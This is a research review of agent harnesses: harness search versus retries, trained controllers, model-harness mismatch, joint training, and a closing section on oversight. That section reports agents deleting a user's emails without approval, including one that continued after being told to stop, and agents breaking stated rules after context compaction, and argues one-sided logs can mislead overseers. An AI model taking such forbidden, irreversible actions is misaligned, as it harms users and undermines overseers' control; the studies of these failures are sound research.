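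The HotpotQA shortfall persisted, though. All 40 candidates from one search stayed below the larger model on the hard questions, although they were tested on the same questions and so aren't 40 independent results. Kim and colleagues then ran a search that emphasised hard questions. The resulting harness made the agent more reliable on these questions without letting it solve any more of them. Pass@1 rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost equal to the larger model's 59.5%, but pass@128 stayed at 73.2%.

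### A new search query

One HotpotQA question depended on the producer of the film *Blow Out*, George Litto. The original harness allows two searches, and the second restated the question. In 128 runs, the harness never retrieved the document about Litto. The agent concluded that the sources didn't mention the producer and never answered correctly.

The optimised harness used its second search to look up the name identified from the first. It retrieved the right document in 125 of 128 runs, and the agent answered correctly in 122. The model and the document collection were the same as before. Retrying with the old harness would probably never have helped, because the model kept answering without the fact it needed.

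This is a clear gain in the range of solvable tasks. It also suggests that the prediction datasets offered fewer such gains because a harness there can rearrange a fixed set of examples but can't find new evidence.

### Comparing a search with plain retries

A harness search runs the agent many times, so a fair test should compare it with using those runs for retries. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, using Terminal-Bench 2.1, the corrected version of Terminal-Bench 2.0. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, gave every method five attempts or rounds per task, and averaged the results over two runs.

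| Method | Without tests, one final answer | With tests, best of five |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, starting harness | 68.2% | – |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One harness revised for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| A separate harness revised for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

When the model had no access to the benchmark's tests and had to judge its own work (first column), five separate attempts beat the harness revised for all tasks by 4.9 points. When the tests could be used to pick out a successful attempt (second column), the difference was 3 points.

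The second comparison is less lopsided than the paper makes it look. The paper lists 82.0% as the pass@1 of separate attempts and 69.7% as that of the revised harness, but only the 82.0% comes from using the tests to choose the best of five attempts.

A revised harness should have an advantage over retries when there are many new tasks, because the search for it happens once, whereas retries take extra computation on every task. To test this, Wang, Zhu and colleagues searched on 45 tasks, used another 10 to choose a harness and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after the search. Thirty-four tasks may be too few to detect a gain of a few points, and the search ran for half as many rounds as AHE's developers used for the same method. Still, the result gives no reason to prefer the search over retries on this benchmark.

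Some other searches do help on new tasks. Life-Harness did so in environments with fixed rules. *AutoSaddler* (2026) reports a gain of 5.9 points on GAIA2, a benchmark for general assistants, after a search on a different set of training tasks. The harness from an independent repeat of the main search also scored well above reruns of the original harness. *HarnessCompass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) rejects edits that refer to particular tasks or tests, and reports that its harness also helps on held-out tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the harness raised GPT-5.4's pass@1 from 54% to 66%, but a rise in pass@1 alone doesn't show whether the agent can solve a wider range of tasks.

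Long games gave the opposite result from Terminal-Bench. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent must discover the rules and goals of 25 unfamiliar games. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared repeated refinement under a fixed harness with a setup in which the agent revised its harness as it played, with 2,000 actions allowed in each case. Revising the harness raised Claude Opus 4.8's average score from 43.3 to 77.5, with better results in 19 games and worse results in four. GPT-5.6 Terra's average score rose from 21.1 to 38.2.

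The agents wrote tools for themselves, including one that compares successive images of the game. On one game, GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 11.8 to 100. The benchmark scores efficiency as well as completion, so higher averages can reflect both a wider range of solvable tasks and more efficient play, but a jump that large is hard to attribute to efficiency alone. On EdgeBench, another set of games, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 13% and GPT-5.4 gained 8.5%.

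Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that a plain shell is enough for most solvable Terminal-Bench tasks, so the remaining failures depend on the model. This fits the George Litto case. A new harness is more likely to widen the range of tasks an agent can solve when it supplies missing information or tools.

### Writing a better harness and benefiting from one

A model that is good at revising harnesses isn't necessarily good at using them. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the two skills separately in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*. They first kept the acting models the same and had seven different models revise the harness. On each of three benchmarks, the average gains from the best and worst revisers differed by at most 3.1 points. On SkillsBench, which tests agents' use of written procedures, a 9-billion-parameter model produced the largest gain, 3.8 points, compared with 2.3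 for Claude Opus 4.6.

This seems to conflict with the large differences between optimisers that Ursekar and colleagues found. However, the revisers in this study wrote only procedures, prompts and memories, while the optimisers in HarnessOpt-Bench could rewrite the whole program. Small models may be good enough to write advice but not to redesign software.

Lin, Wu and colleagues then varied the acting model and recorded its best gain with any of three revisers. On SWE-bench Verified, the middle of the range benefited most:

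| Acting model | Original pass rate | Best gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 |

Weak models have more failures to fix than strong ones, but they often don't use the help they are given. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B opened at least one of the available procedures in 25% of its runs, compared with 96% for Claude Opus 4.6. In the runs where it opened one, Qwen3-32B followed the advice 14% of the time, compared with 76% for Claude Opus 4.6. It also followed the advice less as a run went on.

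These differences in pass rate don't show whether the agents became more reliable on tasks they could already solve or became able to solve new ones. GPT-OSS-120B's rise from 0% to 7% on SkillsBench could reflect a wider range of solvable tasks, but a zero pass rate without many repeated attempts doesn't establish that the model couldn't solve them before.

### What carries over to trained controllers

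The studies by Kim, Wang and Lin concern harnesses that a program revised, and their results may not apply to trained controllers, for which there is less evidence. Wang and colleagues ran HarnessBridge only once per task, which is too few times to separate reliability from range. Yi and Song repeated their HarnessMDP tasks but report average scores, which don't separate the two either.

The way developers train controllers favours reliability. HarnessBridge imitates decisions from solved tasks, and HarnessMDP can only strengthen behaviour that already appears in its stored runs. Reinforcement learning can discover new behaviour, but it needs some attempts to go better than others.

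Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, show how this works in a controller that watches a frozen agent and steers it when it drifts from its goal. A quick yes-or-no judgement decides whether to intervene, and a slower reasoning step writes the intervention. During training, the system returns to an earlier moment in a run, tries several interventions and also lets the agent continue without one. Intervention j gets the score

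Aⱼ = [Rⱼ − mean(U)] / std(U), with U = {R₁, …, R_G, b}

Here Rⱼ is the average result after intervention j, and b is the average result without any intervention. Including b is useful because training then compares the interventions with plain continuation. If every continuation fails, though, all the results are equal and the controller learns nothing about how to intervene at that point, so it can't learn from tasks that none of the interventions it tries can solve.

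Across seven question-answering benchmarks, the trained controller raised performance by 6.66 points with an average of 0.93 interventions per task, while an untrained one raised it by 1.84 points. Shen and colleagues describe an agent that had found the name it needed but made three more searches about the same film. Redirecting the agent saves steps, so if it has a step limit, it could solve longer tasks that it would otherwise not finish.

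The training method may also matter. Zhai and colleagues trained the acting model itself on 200 problems, either by imitating expert runs or by reinforcement learning. They then tested it on 100 questions that required one search to build on another, with 64 attempts at each. The original model solved 77 at least once, the imitation-trained model 73 and the reinforcement-trained model 81. Reinforcement learning solved nine questions that imitation didn't, while imitation solved only one that reinforcement learning didn't. That gap is unlikely to be chance, but the difference between the original model's 77 and reinforcement learning's 81 could be. The experiment didn't train a controller, but if controllers behaved the same way, imitation would be more likely than reinforcement learning to narrow the range of solvable tasks.

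A controller can also be useful by reducing the number of steps an agent takes, even if it doesn't improve reliability or range. *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025) describes a trained advisor that kept a coding agent's success rate at its original 61.2% while reducing the average number of steps to 14.4. An untrained advisor reduced the average to 13.7 steps, but the success rate fell to 52.6%.

### What a fair comparison needs

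The first requirement is equal compute, including attempts made inside the harness. Ursekar and colleagues describe a search in which Claude Opus 5 improved a document-search agent partly by having it do the research up to six times in parallel and merge the answers. One call to such a harness counts as one attempt in pass@1, but it should be compared with several calls to the original. The total should also include a controller's own computation.

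Harnesses can differ more in token use than in success rate. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compares three harnesses on 642 tasks and finds almost no difference in accuracy for two of the models. One of those models, Kimi K3, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one harness and 2.6 million with another.

A retry baseline gives the old harness the same budget and the same way of choosing an answer as the new one. If tests select the best attempt for one system, they must do so for the other. This baseline is especially important for a controller that rejects actions or restarts failed work, because it already provides retries within the run.

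Comparing a smaller model plus a controller with a larger model is useful because a buyer can often pay for the larger model instead of building a controller. The comparison doesn't necessarily equalize compute, and the scoring must treat both models alike. On HotpotQA, exact matching scored Qwen3-32B below Qwen3-8B because the larger model often answered in full sentences. For example, "Marcy Playground was formed first" counted as wrong when the expected answer was "Marcy Playground". When Kim and colleagues switched to a scorer that accepts such answers, Qwen3-32B scored higher than Qwen3-8B. Under exact matching, a harness that only shortened answers could have appeared to make the model more capable.

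Researchers should repeat both the agent's runs and the search or training that produced the harness. Even two runs per task are informative. *The Last Mile to the Real World* (2026) reports pass@2 and pass^2, the share of tasks solved both times, alongside pass@1. With exactly two runs,

pass@1 = (pass@2 + pass^2) / 2

If pass@1 rises by 10 points and pass@2 doesn't change, pass^2 rises by 20 points, and the measured gain is entirely in reliability. Two runs can't detect rare successes, so a claim about the range of solvable tasks needs many more runs.

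Researchers also need to split results by difficulty, because success depends far more on the task than on the harness. In the *SWE-Bench Pro V2* comparison, the task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. The difficulty groups should come from the benchmark's own labels or from a separate set of runs. If researchers label a task "unsolvable" because the old harness failed in the runs used for the comparison, some of those failures will have been bad luck. The new harness will then appear to widen the agent's range even if it is no better than the old one.

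## How a model and its harness come to depend on each other

Most of the comparisons so far keep the acting model frozen and change what surrounds it. But developers also train models inside a harness, and a model can then learn habits that suit only that harness. When a model scores badly with a new harness, the harness may be worse, or the model may not have learned to use it. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, separate these explanations mathematically and test them on tasks small enough for exact calculation.

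### Ceiling and mismatch

Mu and colleagues define an action as what the harness finally executes, such as a click on a particular button. Two outputs in different formats are the same action if they run the same query. The harness determines how the situation is presented to the model and how the model's text becomes an action, so the same weights can give different action probabilities under different harnesses.

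Let Π(a | s) be the probability that the model, working through a given harness, takes action a in situation s. Its return is

J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − τ log [Π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ)] ) ]

Here r is the reward, and γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The last term penalises the model for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. In the main experiments, π_ref is the model before training.

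The ceiling C is the best return that any policy could reach under the harness. The mismatch M is the return that this model loses by not acting optimally under it. Therefore

J = C − M

So far this only defines M. The useful part is a formula for M, which Mu and colleagues take from earlier work on this kind of penalised control problem:

M = τ E[ Σₜ γᵗ KL(Π(· | sₜ) ‖ Π*(· | sₜ)) ]

Π* is the optimal policy, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. If the model makes one decision and an optimal policy makes all the later ones, the lost return is τ times the divergence at that decision. Each further decision the model makes adds its own loss, through the end of the run. The average is over situations the model reaches, so a small error in a common situation can reduce the return more than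 a large error in a situation that never comes up.

Training the model under a fixed harness can change only M, but changing the harness can change both C and M. A test that changes the harness while the model is frozen therefore measures their combined effect.

The optimal policy also has a simple form:

Π*(a | s) ∝ exp(F*(s, a) / τ), with F*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) + τ log π_ref(a | s)

Q* is the long-term value of an action, and the score F* combines this value with the action's probability under the reference policy. The ratio between two actions' probabilities therefore determines the difference between their scores. A fully trained model contains none of the harness's code, but its probabilities encode which actions were better under that harness, and by how much. The paper's title refers to this.

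### Reversing the order of the fields

Mu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, on three browser tasks from the MiniWoB++ collection. The tasks were to tick the requested checkboxes, to tick boxes whose labels were synonyms of the requested words, and to click numbers in ascending order. Every prompt listed all available actions with a one-letter code for each, so the researchers could read off the exact probability of each action and calculate the optimal policy.

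Researchers trained a copy of the model under each of six harnesses and then tested every copy under all six. Under each harness, the copy with preferences closest to the optimum was the one trained under that harness.

Next they froze the copy trained under the plainest harness and changed only how the prompt was presented. The information, the actions, their effects, the rewards and the reference policy stayed the same, so the ceiling couldn't change.

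| Presentation | Situations where the top choice changed | Return J | Mismatch M | J + M | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0.423 | 0.015 | 0.438 | 85.0% |
| Fields in reverse order | 52.0% | −0.046 | 0.484 | 0.438 | 19.2% |
| Action menu as a list | 9.2% | 0.415 | 0.023 | 0.438 | 86.0% |
| Action codes shifted by one | 27.7% | 0.289 | 0.148 | 0.437 | 57.1% |
| Action codes reversed | 30.0% | 0.308 | 0.130 | 0.438 | 68.2% |
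| Action codes shuffled | 25.3% | 0.328 | 0.110 | 0.438 | 67.6% |

Return and mismatch add up to the same ceiling in every row, apart from rounding. Reversing the order of the main fields, such as the instruction, the page state and the available actions, cut success from 85.0% to 19.2%, although the right action in every situation had not changed.

The average size of the change in the model's preferences is a poor predictor of how much return is lost. Reversing the fields changed the model's scores by 0.200 on average and shifting the codes changed them by 0.181, but reversing the fields reduced return by more than three times as much. This fits the formula for M, in which the loss depends on which decisions change and how often those decisions come up.

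The model was small and was trained with a single format. The test also included only the trained model, so it can't show how much of this fragility came from training.

### Where the errors come from

When a developer moves a trained model from harness 1 to harness 2, the error in its scores splits into three parts:

F̂₂ − F₂* = (F₁* − F₂*) + (F̂₁ − F₁*) + (F̂₂ − F̂₁)

F̂ stands for the scores implied by the model's actual probabilities, and F* for the optimal ones. Both are relative to the average score in each situation, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change any decision.

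- Target shift, F₁* − F₂*, is the change in what is optimal. A new tool may make an old routine wasteful.
- Training residual, F̂₁ − F₁*, is the error that the model already had under the old harness.
- Readout drift, F̂₂ − F̂₁, is the change in the preferences that the same weights express when they receive the situation in a different form.

The parts can reinforce or cancel each other, so their sizes don't simply add up. In the reordering test, the target shift was zero, so readout drift caused all of the additional loss.

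A developer can remove readout drift by restoring the old presentation, which loses nothing if the new one has no other benefit. But if the optimal actions have changed, restoring the old presentation won't help, and the model has to learn the new actions.

### A harness that first made the model worse

A two-action example from the paper shows how a better harness can look worse when the model is frozen. The old harness gives a reward of 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, while the new one gives 0 for the first and u for the second. With τ = 0.5 and a reference policy that picks each action equally often, the best policy under the old harness chooses the first action 88% of the time.

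If u is 3, the ceiling rises from 0.72 to 2.65, but the return of a frozen model that is still more likely to choose the first action falls from 0.72 to 0.19. A test with this model would favour the new harness only if the second action's reward were greater than e², or about 7.4.

Mu and colleagues saw a similar effect in the browser tasks when they added batched clicks, which let the model make two clicks in one decision. All the old actions remained available. The ceiling rose by 0.012, but the frozen model's mismatch rose by 0.123. They then gave two copies of the model the same amount of further training, one under the old harness and one under the new.

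| Model | Harness in the test | Return | Mismatch | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Old | 0.423 | 0.015 | 85.0% |
| Original | New | 0.313 | 0.137 | 72.9% |
| Trained further under the old harness | Old | 0.423 | 0.015 | 83.4% |
| Trained further under the new harness | New | 0.431 | 0.019 | 88.2% |
| Trained further under the new harness | Old | 0.386 | 0.051 | 78.3% |

The best combination included the harness that had lowered the frozen model's success rate by 12 points. The last row shows that adapting made the model perform worse with the harness it had originally learned.

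Further training gives a net gain in return if the remaining mismatch is smaller than the gain in the ceiling plus the original pair's mismatch. Here that threshold was 0.012 + 0.015, or 0.027, and the final mismatch was 0.019. The resulting gain of 0.008 is small, and its 95% interval of 0.001 to 0.014 accounts for variation between tasks but not between training runs. Part of the higher ceiling comes from discounting, which shrinks the reward less when a task takes fewer decisions. The success rate isn't discounted, and it ended 4.8 points above that of the copy that continued under the old harness.

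There are 30 ways to move a trained model from one of the six harnesses to another, and a test with the frozen model rejected 22 of them. In 13 of those 22, the new ceiling was so low that no model could have beaten the original pair. The researchers trained the model further in the other nine, and seven ended with a higher return than the original pair, so about a third of the rejections were mistakes. In the eight cases with advance predictions, the size of the initial loss barely correlated with the eventual gain (rank correlation 0.17), whereas predictions based on ceiling and mismatch ranked the gains well (0.95).

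A harness can have a higher ceiling without making more possible. One of the six harnesses has the same actions as the plainest one and only adds instructions, yet its ceiling is 0.081 higher. The instructions change how the reference model behaves, which changes the penalty for acting well. In one of the seven successful moves to a new harness, the return rose by 0.045 while the success rate fell by half a point.

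### Estimates for coding agents

Nobody can calculate the optimal policy for an agent working at a command line, so Mu and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-5.6-luna, in its place. They ran a frozen 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-9B, under five coding harnesses on three of the 39 tasks in Terminal-Bench Lite. At each recorded decision, they sampled many outputs from both models and sorted them into 13 categories, such as inspecting files, modifying them and planning. They estimated the ceiling as the stronger model's success minus a penalty for acting differently from the smaller one, and they estimated the mismatch from the differences between the two models' choices.

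| Harness | Decisions per run | Ceiling | Mismatch | Ceiling − mismatch | Accuracy on all 39 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminus-2 | 4.9 | 0.431 | 0.134 | 0.297 | 64.1% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 8.6 | 0.631 | 0.335 | 0.296 | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 8.6 | 0.590 | 0.382 | 0.208 | 54.7% |
| Pi coding-agent | 6.6 | 0.383 | 0.206 | 0.177 | 51.3% |
| DeepAgents | 14.2 | 0.261 | 0.429 | −0.168 | 47.9% |

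Ranking the harnesses by the difference between the two estimates gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy, which neither estimate does alone. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because the estimates come from three tasks and the top two harnesses are practically tied. Their accuracies are also hard to tell apart, with standard deviations of 5.1 and 7.8 points over three runs.

The estimates are also on the wrong scale. In this set-up the exact difference would equal the model's probability of success, which can't be negative, but the estimate for DeepAgents is −0.168. A suboptimal stand-in underestimates the ceiling, so the estimates can at most be used to rank harnesses.

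The number of decisions is informative, though. DeepAgents and Terminus-2 have nearly the same estimated mismatch per decision, about 0.03, but the model makes almost three times as many decisions under DeepAgents. A controller that rejects commands and prompts the model to try again also adds decisions, and the model can lose return at each one.

Precise measurement takes many model queries even where the optimum is known. In the browser tasks, the sampling method that was accurate enough to predict small differences needed about 42,600 per task and condition.

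### A controller in front of a frozen model

A trained controller is part of the harness, so training it around a frozen model can change both the ceiling and the mismatch. The reward is usually task success, which doesn't separate the two effects. A compressor can increase its reward by keeping facts that any model would need, or by writing notes in a style that suits this particular model but may not help another. AdaCoM's managers, for example, learned to leave far less text for DeepSeek-V3 than for GLM-4.5-Air.

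A controller that edits the history also changes the form of the prompt from step to step. HarnessBridge adds an index at the top and replaces old turns with summaries, so it could cause readout drift even if it kept every relevant fact. The controller studies don't isolate this effect. A developer could measure it by rearranging the prompt in the same way without removing any information, then checking how often the acting model's decision changes.

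The reported transfer results suggest that collapses like the one in the browser tasks are uncommon with general-purpose models. HarnessBridge, trained on one model's decisions, didn't lower the Terminal-Bench score of any of the six other models tested with it. Life-Harness, built from the failures of one small model, helped in most combinations of model and environment. Liu and colleagues also cite a comparison by Liu and Han of seven models in three coding harnesses. On its hard tasks, the median share of results that flipped between pass and fail when the harness changed was 13%, the same as when the same harness was run again.

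This is probably because general-purpose models were trained on text in many formats, whereas Mu and colleagues' model was trained with only one. They cite an earlier result that fits this explanation. In the GUI-360° dataset of computer-use tasks, adding accessibility information and replacing screen coordinates with element names made GPT-4o more accurate but a fine-tuned Qwen model less accurate. The risk is therefore probably highest for companies that fine-tune a model inside one harness and later put a new controller in front of it.

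A controller can transfer well to a new model even when the mismatch between them is large. If the controller raises the best achievable score by more than the mismatch takes away, the measured score still improves, and the developer won't notice the part of the gain that the model failed to use. The transfer results are also averages over tasks, so it is hard to tell from them which decisions changed. The developer needs to test the controller again whenever a provider replaces the acting model, even if the controller's weights haven't changed.

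### Moving control into the model

Another response to this dependence is to teach the model to do the harness's work. *Harness Annealing* tries this with questions about code repositories, where an agent can search and read files but not change them. It uses four harnesses, each containing everything in the one before:

| Harness | What it adds | What the model must do without it |
|---|---|---|
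| Tools only | Tools for searching and reading, safeguards and a token budget | (always present) |
| State | Recent history, a record of progress and detection of repeated actions | Keep track of evidence and gaps |
| Workflow | A sequence of locating, reading, connecting and answering | Decide when to move to the next stage |
| Verification | Checks on the draft answer and up to two repair searches | Judge whether the evidence supports the answer |

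Training a model on successful runs that used the full harness doesn't necessarily teach it these decisions. In such a run, the agent may keep investigating because the verifier rejected a draft. A model that imitates the run learns what to do after a rejection, but it may never learn to notice weak evidence by itself.

The researchers therefore turned the harness's decisions into text for the model to produce. They split each run at its decision points into an observation, a piece of reasoning and an action. Fixed rules wrote control judgements into the reasoning, such as whether the draft needs more evidence, based on what had happened in the run. The training loss covers the reasoning and the action:

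L = −E[ Σₜ log π(thinkₜ, actₜ | obsₜ) ]

The observation can still contain some of the harness's hints, but the model has to write the judgement too.

Training then reduces the support in stages. The model learns first from runs with the full harness, then from runs without verification, then without the workflow, and finally with tools alone. Each later stage includes some examples from the earlier ones, and some stages also include copies with the harness's hints removed. GPT-5.5 produced all the runs used for training, 5,007 after filtering, on 464 questions.

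The table shows average scores out of 100 for the 9-billion-parameter model. GPT-5.5 graded each answer against a reference answer. SWE-QA has 720 questions and the SWE-QA-Pro test set has 260.

| Training so far | SWE-QA, tools only | SWE-QA, full harness | SWE-QA-Pro, tools only | SWE-QA-Pro, full harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.93 | 66.79 | 57.96 | 66.39 |
| Full-harness runs | 71.99 | 75.70 | 74.64 | 78.25 |
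| + runs without verification | 77.41 | 75.66 | 77.06 | 77.54 |
| + runs without workflow | 77.00 | 76.45 | 77.73 | 78.30 |
| + runs with tools alone | 76.30 | 74.16 | 77.12 | 77.47 |

The paper's main result compares the second row with the fourth. With tools alone, the score rose by 5.01 points on SWE-QA and 3.09 on SWE-QA-Pro, to about the level the model had reached with the full harness before the support was reduced. The extra support added 7 to 8 points before any training, but less than one point after the fourth row's training.

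Most of the improvement came from the earlier training on full-harness runs, which added 12 to 17 points with tools alone. The last stage, which used runs like those the model would face without support, lowered all four scores by 0.6 to 2.3 points.

With a 35-billion-parameter model, the gains with tools alone were only 0.40 and 1.36 points. This model already depended less on the harness before training, when it scored 78.14 on SWE-QA with tools alone and 76.23 with the full harness. Its average score across both benchmarks and all four harnesses was highest before the support was reduced.

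A simpler method did almost as well on one benchmark. The researchers trained another 9-billion-parameter model only on tools-only runs, with the same kind of written judgements. With tools alone, it scored 77.52 on SWE-QA-Pro, against 77.73 for the staged method. The difference was larger on SWE-QA, 72.48 against 77.00, but the staged model had more training. The experiment had one training run per method and no comparison with equal training, so it can't show that gradually removing support caused the improvement. GPT-5.5 was both teacher and grader, which could also inflate the gains over the untrained model if it gives higher scores to answers written in its own style.

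A test of when to stop searching provides better evidence that the model learned to make a control decision. The researchers took 395 recorded decision points, removed the harness's hints from the prompts and checked whether the model would continue searching or answer. Its macro-F1 score, which gives both choices equal weight, rose from 64.4% after the full-harness training to 87.8% after the last stage. With all the hints present, the score fell slightly, from 95.7% to 94.0%. The model saw the original reasoning before each choice, so the test doesn't show that it could have reached the same judgement without it.

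Unlike EvoHarness-RL, Harness Annealing removes the harness's support, but the model still receives the task and its tool results through an interface. Mu and colleagues' reordering test suggests that a judgement learned this way could change if the prompt's format changed. Testing with four versions of the same harness doesn't rule that out.

### Training the model and the harness together

If the best harness depends on the model and the best training depends on the harness, the gains from improving only one may end too early. *Co-Harness* (2026) describes improving both at once as difficult, because testing a harness takes many full runs and a change in the model's weights can make a planned harness edit pointless. Its method therefore alternates between revising the harness with the model frozen and training the model with the harness fixed. *VACE* (2026) also alternates, and keeps a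 harness revision only if it passes a validation test.

Whether the model or the harness needs work first depends on the task. In *WHALE* (2026), harness search alone matched the best accuracy from weight training on search questions, with far fewer runs. In mathematics, harness search helped only after the model had received some training. Alternating small updates to the weights and the harness also worked better than training the weights fully and then searching for a harness.

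*HarnessForge* (Chen, Lv and colleagues, 2026) treats each harness and its model as a pair. In each round, GPT-5.5 reads failed runs and edits the harness's planning, tools or memory. The method keeps the two best harnesses and trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each one on successful runs under that harness. After three rounds, the system with a 4-billion-parameter model answered 52.8% of questions correctly on ToolHop, a test of using several tools in sequence, up from 41.0%. Without the adapters it reached 50.3%, and without the harness edits 46.7%. Most of the gain came from revising the harness, and the adapters added about five correct answers out of 195.

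Chen and colleagues also paired harnesses and adapters from different rounds to see whether they had become specialised to each other. On API-Bank, a test of calling software services, the final pair succeeded on 77.2% of tasks. The final harness averaged 71.9% with earlier adapters, and the final adapter averaged 71.1% with earlier harnesses. But the earlier harnesses and adapters may be worse in general, which would lower the mixed scores even without specialisation.

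A fairer test is whether the final pair improved by more than the new harness and new adapter did separately, added together. The original pair scored 69.3%. The new harness alone added about 2.6 points and the new adapter alone about 1.8, which together would give 73.7%. The final pair scored 3.5 points higher than that, which suggests some specialisation, but the percentages imply 114 tasks, so the difference is four tasks.

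Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, call the problem "brain–body mismatch". For example, a model may write its tool calls in XML after the harness has switched to JSON. Their system, CoEvo-RSI, keeps an archive of old harnesses and model versions. It can pair a new harness with any earlier version of the model, or a blend of several, instead of always continuing from the latest one.

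In a run on database queries, the model version from round 3 broke the interface rules relatively often under the harnesses of rounds 4 to 9 but rarely under the harness of round 10. The system brought that version back in round 10, and this pair had the best score of the run. In a separate test on tracing failures in teams of agents, a variant that could use only the latest generation ended with the lowest accuracy at finding the step that went wrong.

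The gains in these narrow fields are large. On smart-home commands involving several devices, success rose from 10.9% for the original 9-billion-parameter model to 75.5%. On TraceElephant, a failure-tracing benchmark that supplied none of the training data, the system identified the responsible agent in 70.8% of cases, compared with 25.6% for the original model, 51.6% for Meta-Harness and 44.3% for reinforcement learning under the initial harness. But reinforcement learning alone was better at finding the exact step where the error occurred, with 35.2% against the system's 28.9%. Su and colleagues present the results as specialisation in one field and don't expect them to carry over to unrelated ones.

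Su and colleagues track mismatch by the share of turns in which the model calls a missing tool or breaks the required format. This is easy to measure but misses many failures. In Mu and colleagues' reordering test, the model always chose a valid action from the menu, so this measure would have stayed at zero while success fell to 19.2%. Similarly, when Su and colleagues trained only the model, it made almost no format errors but found the faulty step in at most 35% of cases.

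*HarnessX* (2026) updates the model and the harness from the same stored runs, so training the model doesn't require collecting separate ones. Its reinforcement learning step compares each run's reward with the average for recent runs of the same task. These runs come from several versions of the harness, so the model learns from strategies that different versions produced.

With a 9-billion-parameter model, joint training raised the best score from 37.4% with harness revision alone to 41.7% on GAIA, and from 49.0% to 54.0% on WebShop, gains of about four and five tasks. The system was revised and scored on the same tasks, so the results don't show that the gains extend to new ones. The comparison also doesn't include training the model alone, so it can't show whether the two kinds of update help each other or whether the model would have improved as much under a fixed harness.

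In each round, HarnessX updates the model and the harness without accounting for the change to the other. It trains the model on runs under older harnesses and revises the harness to address failures of older versions of the model. Each round can therefore create some mismatch between the two that the next round has to remove. Alternating methods avoid this by training the model under the harness it will use.

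*JoMoHa* (2026) also trains the model that proposes the harness edits. In one comparison, the full system reached 97.0%. It reached 90.5% when the proposing model was frozen, 89.5% when only the acting model's weights changed, and 80.5% when only the harness changed.

All these systems revise prompts, settings or code, and none trains a separate runtime controller alongside the acting model. If one did, the weights of both would change. The controller's training examples would come from earlier versions of the acting model, so it might learn to give help that the current version no longer needs.

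## What an overseer can see when a learned controller stands in between

Someone has to check what an agent did, whether it broke a rule and what needs fixing. This overseer may be an engineer reading logs, an outside auditor or another program. A trained controller can make the job harder, and the argument has three steps:

1. To judge a model's action, an overseer needs to know what the model saw when it chose that action.
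2. A controller decides what the model sees and which of its proposals reach the environment.
3. A log from only one side of the controller can therefore mislead the overseer about what caused an action and who is responsible for it.

Most of the evidence comes from harnesses whose summaries a general-purpose model writes, but the argument applies equally to a trained compressor.

### A lost instruction

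In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, asked an agent running in OpenClaw, an open-source harness, to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent began deleting messages anyway. In a post quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, Yue explains that her large inbox had triggered compaction, in which the harness replaces old history with a summary, and that the instruction got lost. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* gives the same account.

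A log of the agent's commands would show a model disobeying its user. If Yue is right, the instruction was no longer in the model's context, but this doesn't explain why the agent kept going after she told it several times to stop. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* adds that she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files and didn't know whether she had missed one. A record of what the model read before each command would show whether the stop messages reached it and whether a "be proactive" instruction remained.

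*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in 100 sessions with the model gpt-oss-120b. The agent never deleted an email without approval before compaction. After compaction and a neutral prompt to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The instruction was missing from 75 of the summaries, including those in 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions. In the other two, the model still had the instruction and broke it, which is a different fault and needs a different remedy. An overseer who sees only the list of deleted emails can't tell the two faults apart.

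Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13. A missing instruction can't explain those 13, but a summary that misstated the task might. In the example the researchers published, the summary had changed a request for suggestions into a task of deleting spam.

### Separating the summariser from the agent

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how much each component contributes to rule-breaking. In each test session, the agent receives a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, does other work, and then gets a request that would break the rule. Across seven models, no agent broke a rule that was still fully visible to it. After one compaction, agents broke the rule 30% of the time, compared with 47% when they had never received it.

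Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table shows how often the agent broke the rule, with 15 runs per cell.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looked safe when it worked from its own summaries, but it broke the rule in about half of the runs when it used another model's. The table shows that violations depend on both the summariser and the agent, although Chen concludes that they depend only on the summariser. With DeepSeek's summaries, the violation rate varied from 33% to 93% depending on the agent. The summariser still matters more, since average rates range from 9% to 60% across the three summarisers and from 29% to 55% across the three agents.

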